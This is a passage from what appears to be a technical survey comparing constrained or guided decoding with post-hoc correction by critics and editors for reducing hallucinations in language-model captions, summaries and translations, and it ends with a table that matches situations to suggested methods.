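Editing did better with three models, and guided search did better with two. If the two sets of captions are treated as independent samples, only the gap for LLaVA is statistically significant. The approaches differed by less than two points on a combined score for correct and missing objects, so neither did better by leaving out many more objects.

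Editing depended more on the quality of the detector than guided search did. When Zohrabi and colleagues removed the detector's information on where an object appears in the caption and how often, LLaVA's rate rose from 17.6 to 37.4 per cent with editing, but only from 25.2 to 29.2 per cent with guided search. This is probably because the search only ranks candidates, so a detector error that affects all of them equally doesn't change the ranking. An editor, by contrast, acts on every false flag and leaves every missed error in place.

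The detector was trained on labels from the same rules used to score the captions, which helps both approaches. A wrong object name is also easier to mark and remove than a wrong relation or date in a summary, so the result may not carry over to text.

### Choosing between the two, or combining them

Correction is often the only option with a commercial model, because most of the decoding methods need token probabilities. But some critics need them too. A prompted language model needs only the text, while Guerreiro and colleagues' detector uses token probabilities, and HaloProbe uses both token probabilities and the model's attention.

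A critic checks the whole text after it is written, while most decoding methods judge each word only by the words before it. A critic can therefore catch wrong relations that checks of single words miss. For example, "The council voted to repair the pool" can be false even if every word in it appears in the source. Decoding methods can stop an error before later sentences build on it, whereas removing a wrong word afterwards doesn't correct the sentences that depend on it.

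Which approach takes less computation depends on how much of the output needs extra work. Context-aware decoding runs the model twice for every token. Replacing 0.4 per cent of translations, and generating ten candidates for each, adds about 4 per cent to the computation, though the user waits much longer for those sentences.

A language-model critic has to read every output, which adds delay and cost. The cardiology system cost about 1.7 cents per question for each run, so the delay may matter more. In *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025), the best editor that ran locally also took much longer than the others. With masked greedy decoding, users can see the text as the model writes it, whereas a corrector has to wait until the output is complete.

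Both approaches can create errors. Constraining decoding can force the model to fill a required field with a false value, and correcting the text afterwards can turn a true claim into a false one. Deleting a sentence adds no new claim, but it can remove a qualification of another sentence.

Constrained decoding and later correction can both abstain. When PINOCCHIO abstains, it withholds the whole summary, while a corrector can drop one claim and keep the others. Huang describes conformal factuality, which scores the claims in a draft and removes the least reliable. It uses labelled examples to set a cut-off that controls the error rate across similar inputs, but it guarantees nothing about any single answer.

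Combining constrained decoding with later correction makes sense when they catch different errors. A mask can enforce rules written in advance, such as a list of permitted names, and a critic can then check the finished text for wrong relations. Using the same classifier for both steps adds little, because the second check will tend to accept whatever the first accepted.

Better decoding also makes the detector's flags less accurate. If it halves the unsupported sentences in the worked example from 100 to 50, the detector makes 40 correct flags and about 48 false ones. Rewriting would still help, reducing the errors from 50 to about 34, but the gain is smaller and the break-even point is closer. The error rate should therefore be measured again after decoding is improved and before automatic rewriting is added.

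| Situation | Start with | Add if needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's interface returns only text | a check of each claim against the source, with deletion of unsupported ones | a second verifier, and a person for claims on which the two disagree |
| An open-weight model writes summaries or answers from a document | greedy decoding or a narrow beam | context-aware decoding or reranking, then a claim check if many errors remain |
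| The output is a form or a choice from a list | a mask that accepts "not stated" | a check of each value against a quotation |
| The words are right but their relations are wrong | a critic that reads the whole text | rewriting, with a second check of every edit |
| Translations are occasionally unrelated to the source | replacement of translations with very low probability | training on the replaced pairs, if volume is high |
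| The reader needs the text immediately | greedy decoding, with a mask where rules apply | training on corrected examples, and later checks of a sample |
| Fewer than about 2 per cent of sentences are unsupported | flags for a person to review | automatic rewriting only if a test shows that it fixes more than it spoils |
| A wrong answer is worse than no answer | abstention, or deletion of doubtful claims | human review of what the system withheld |
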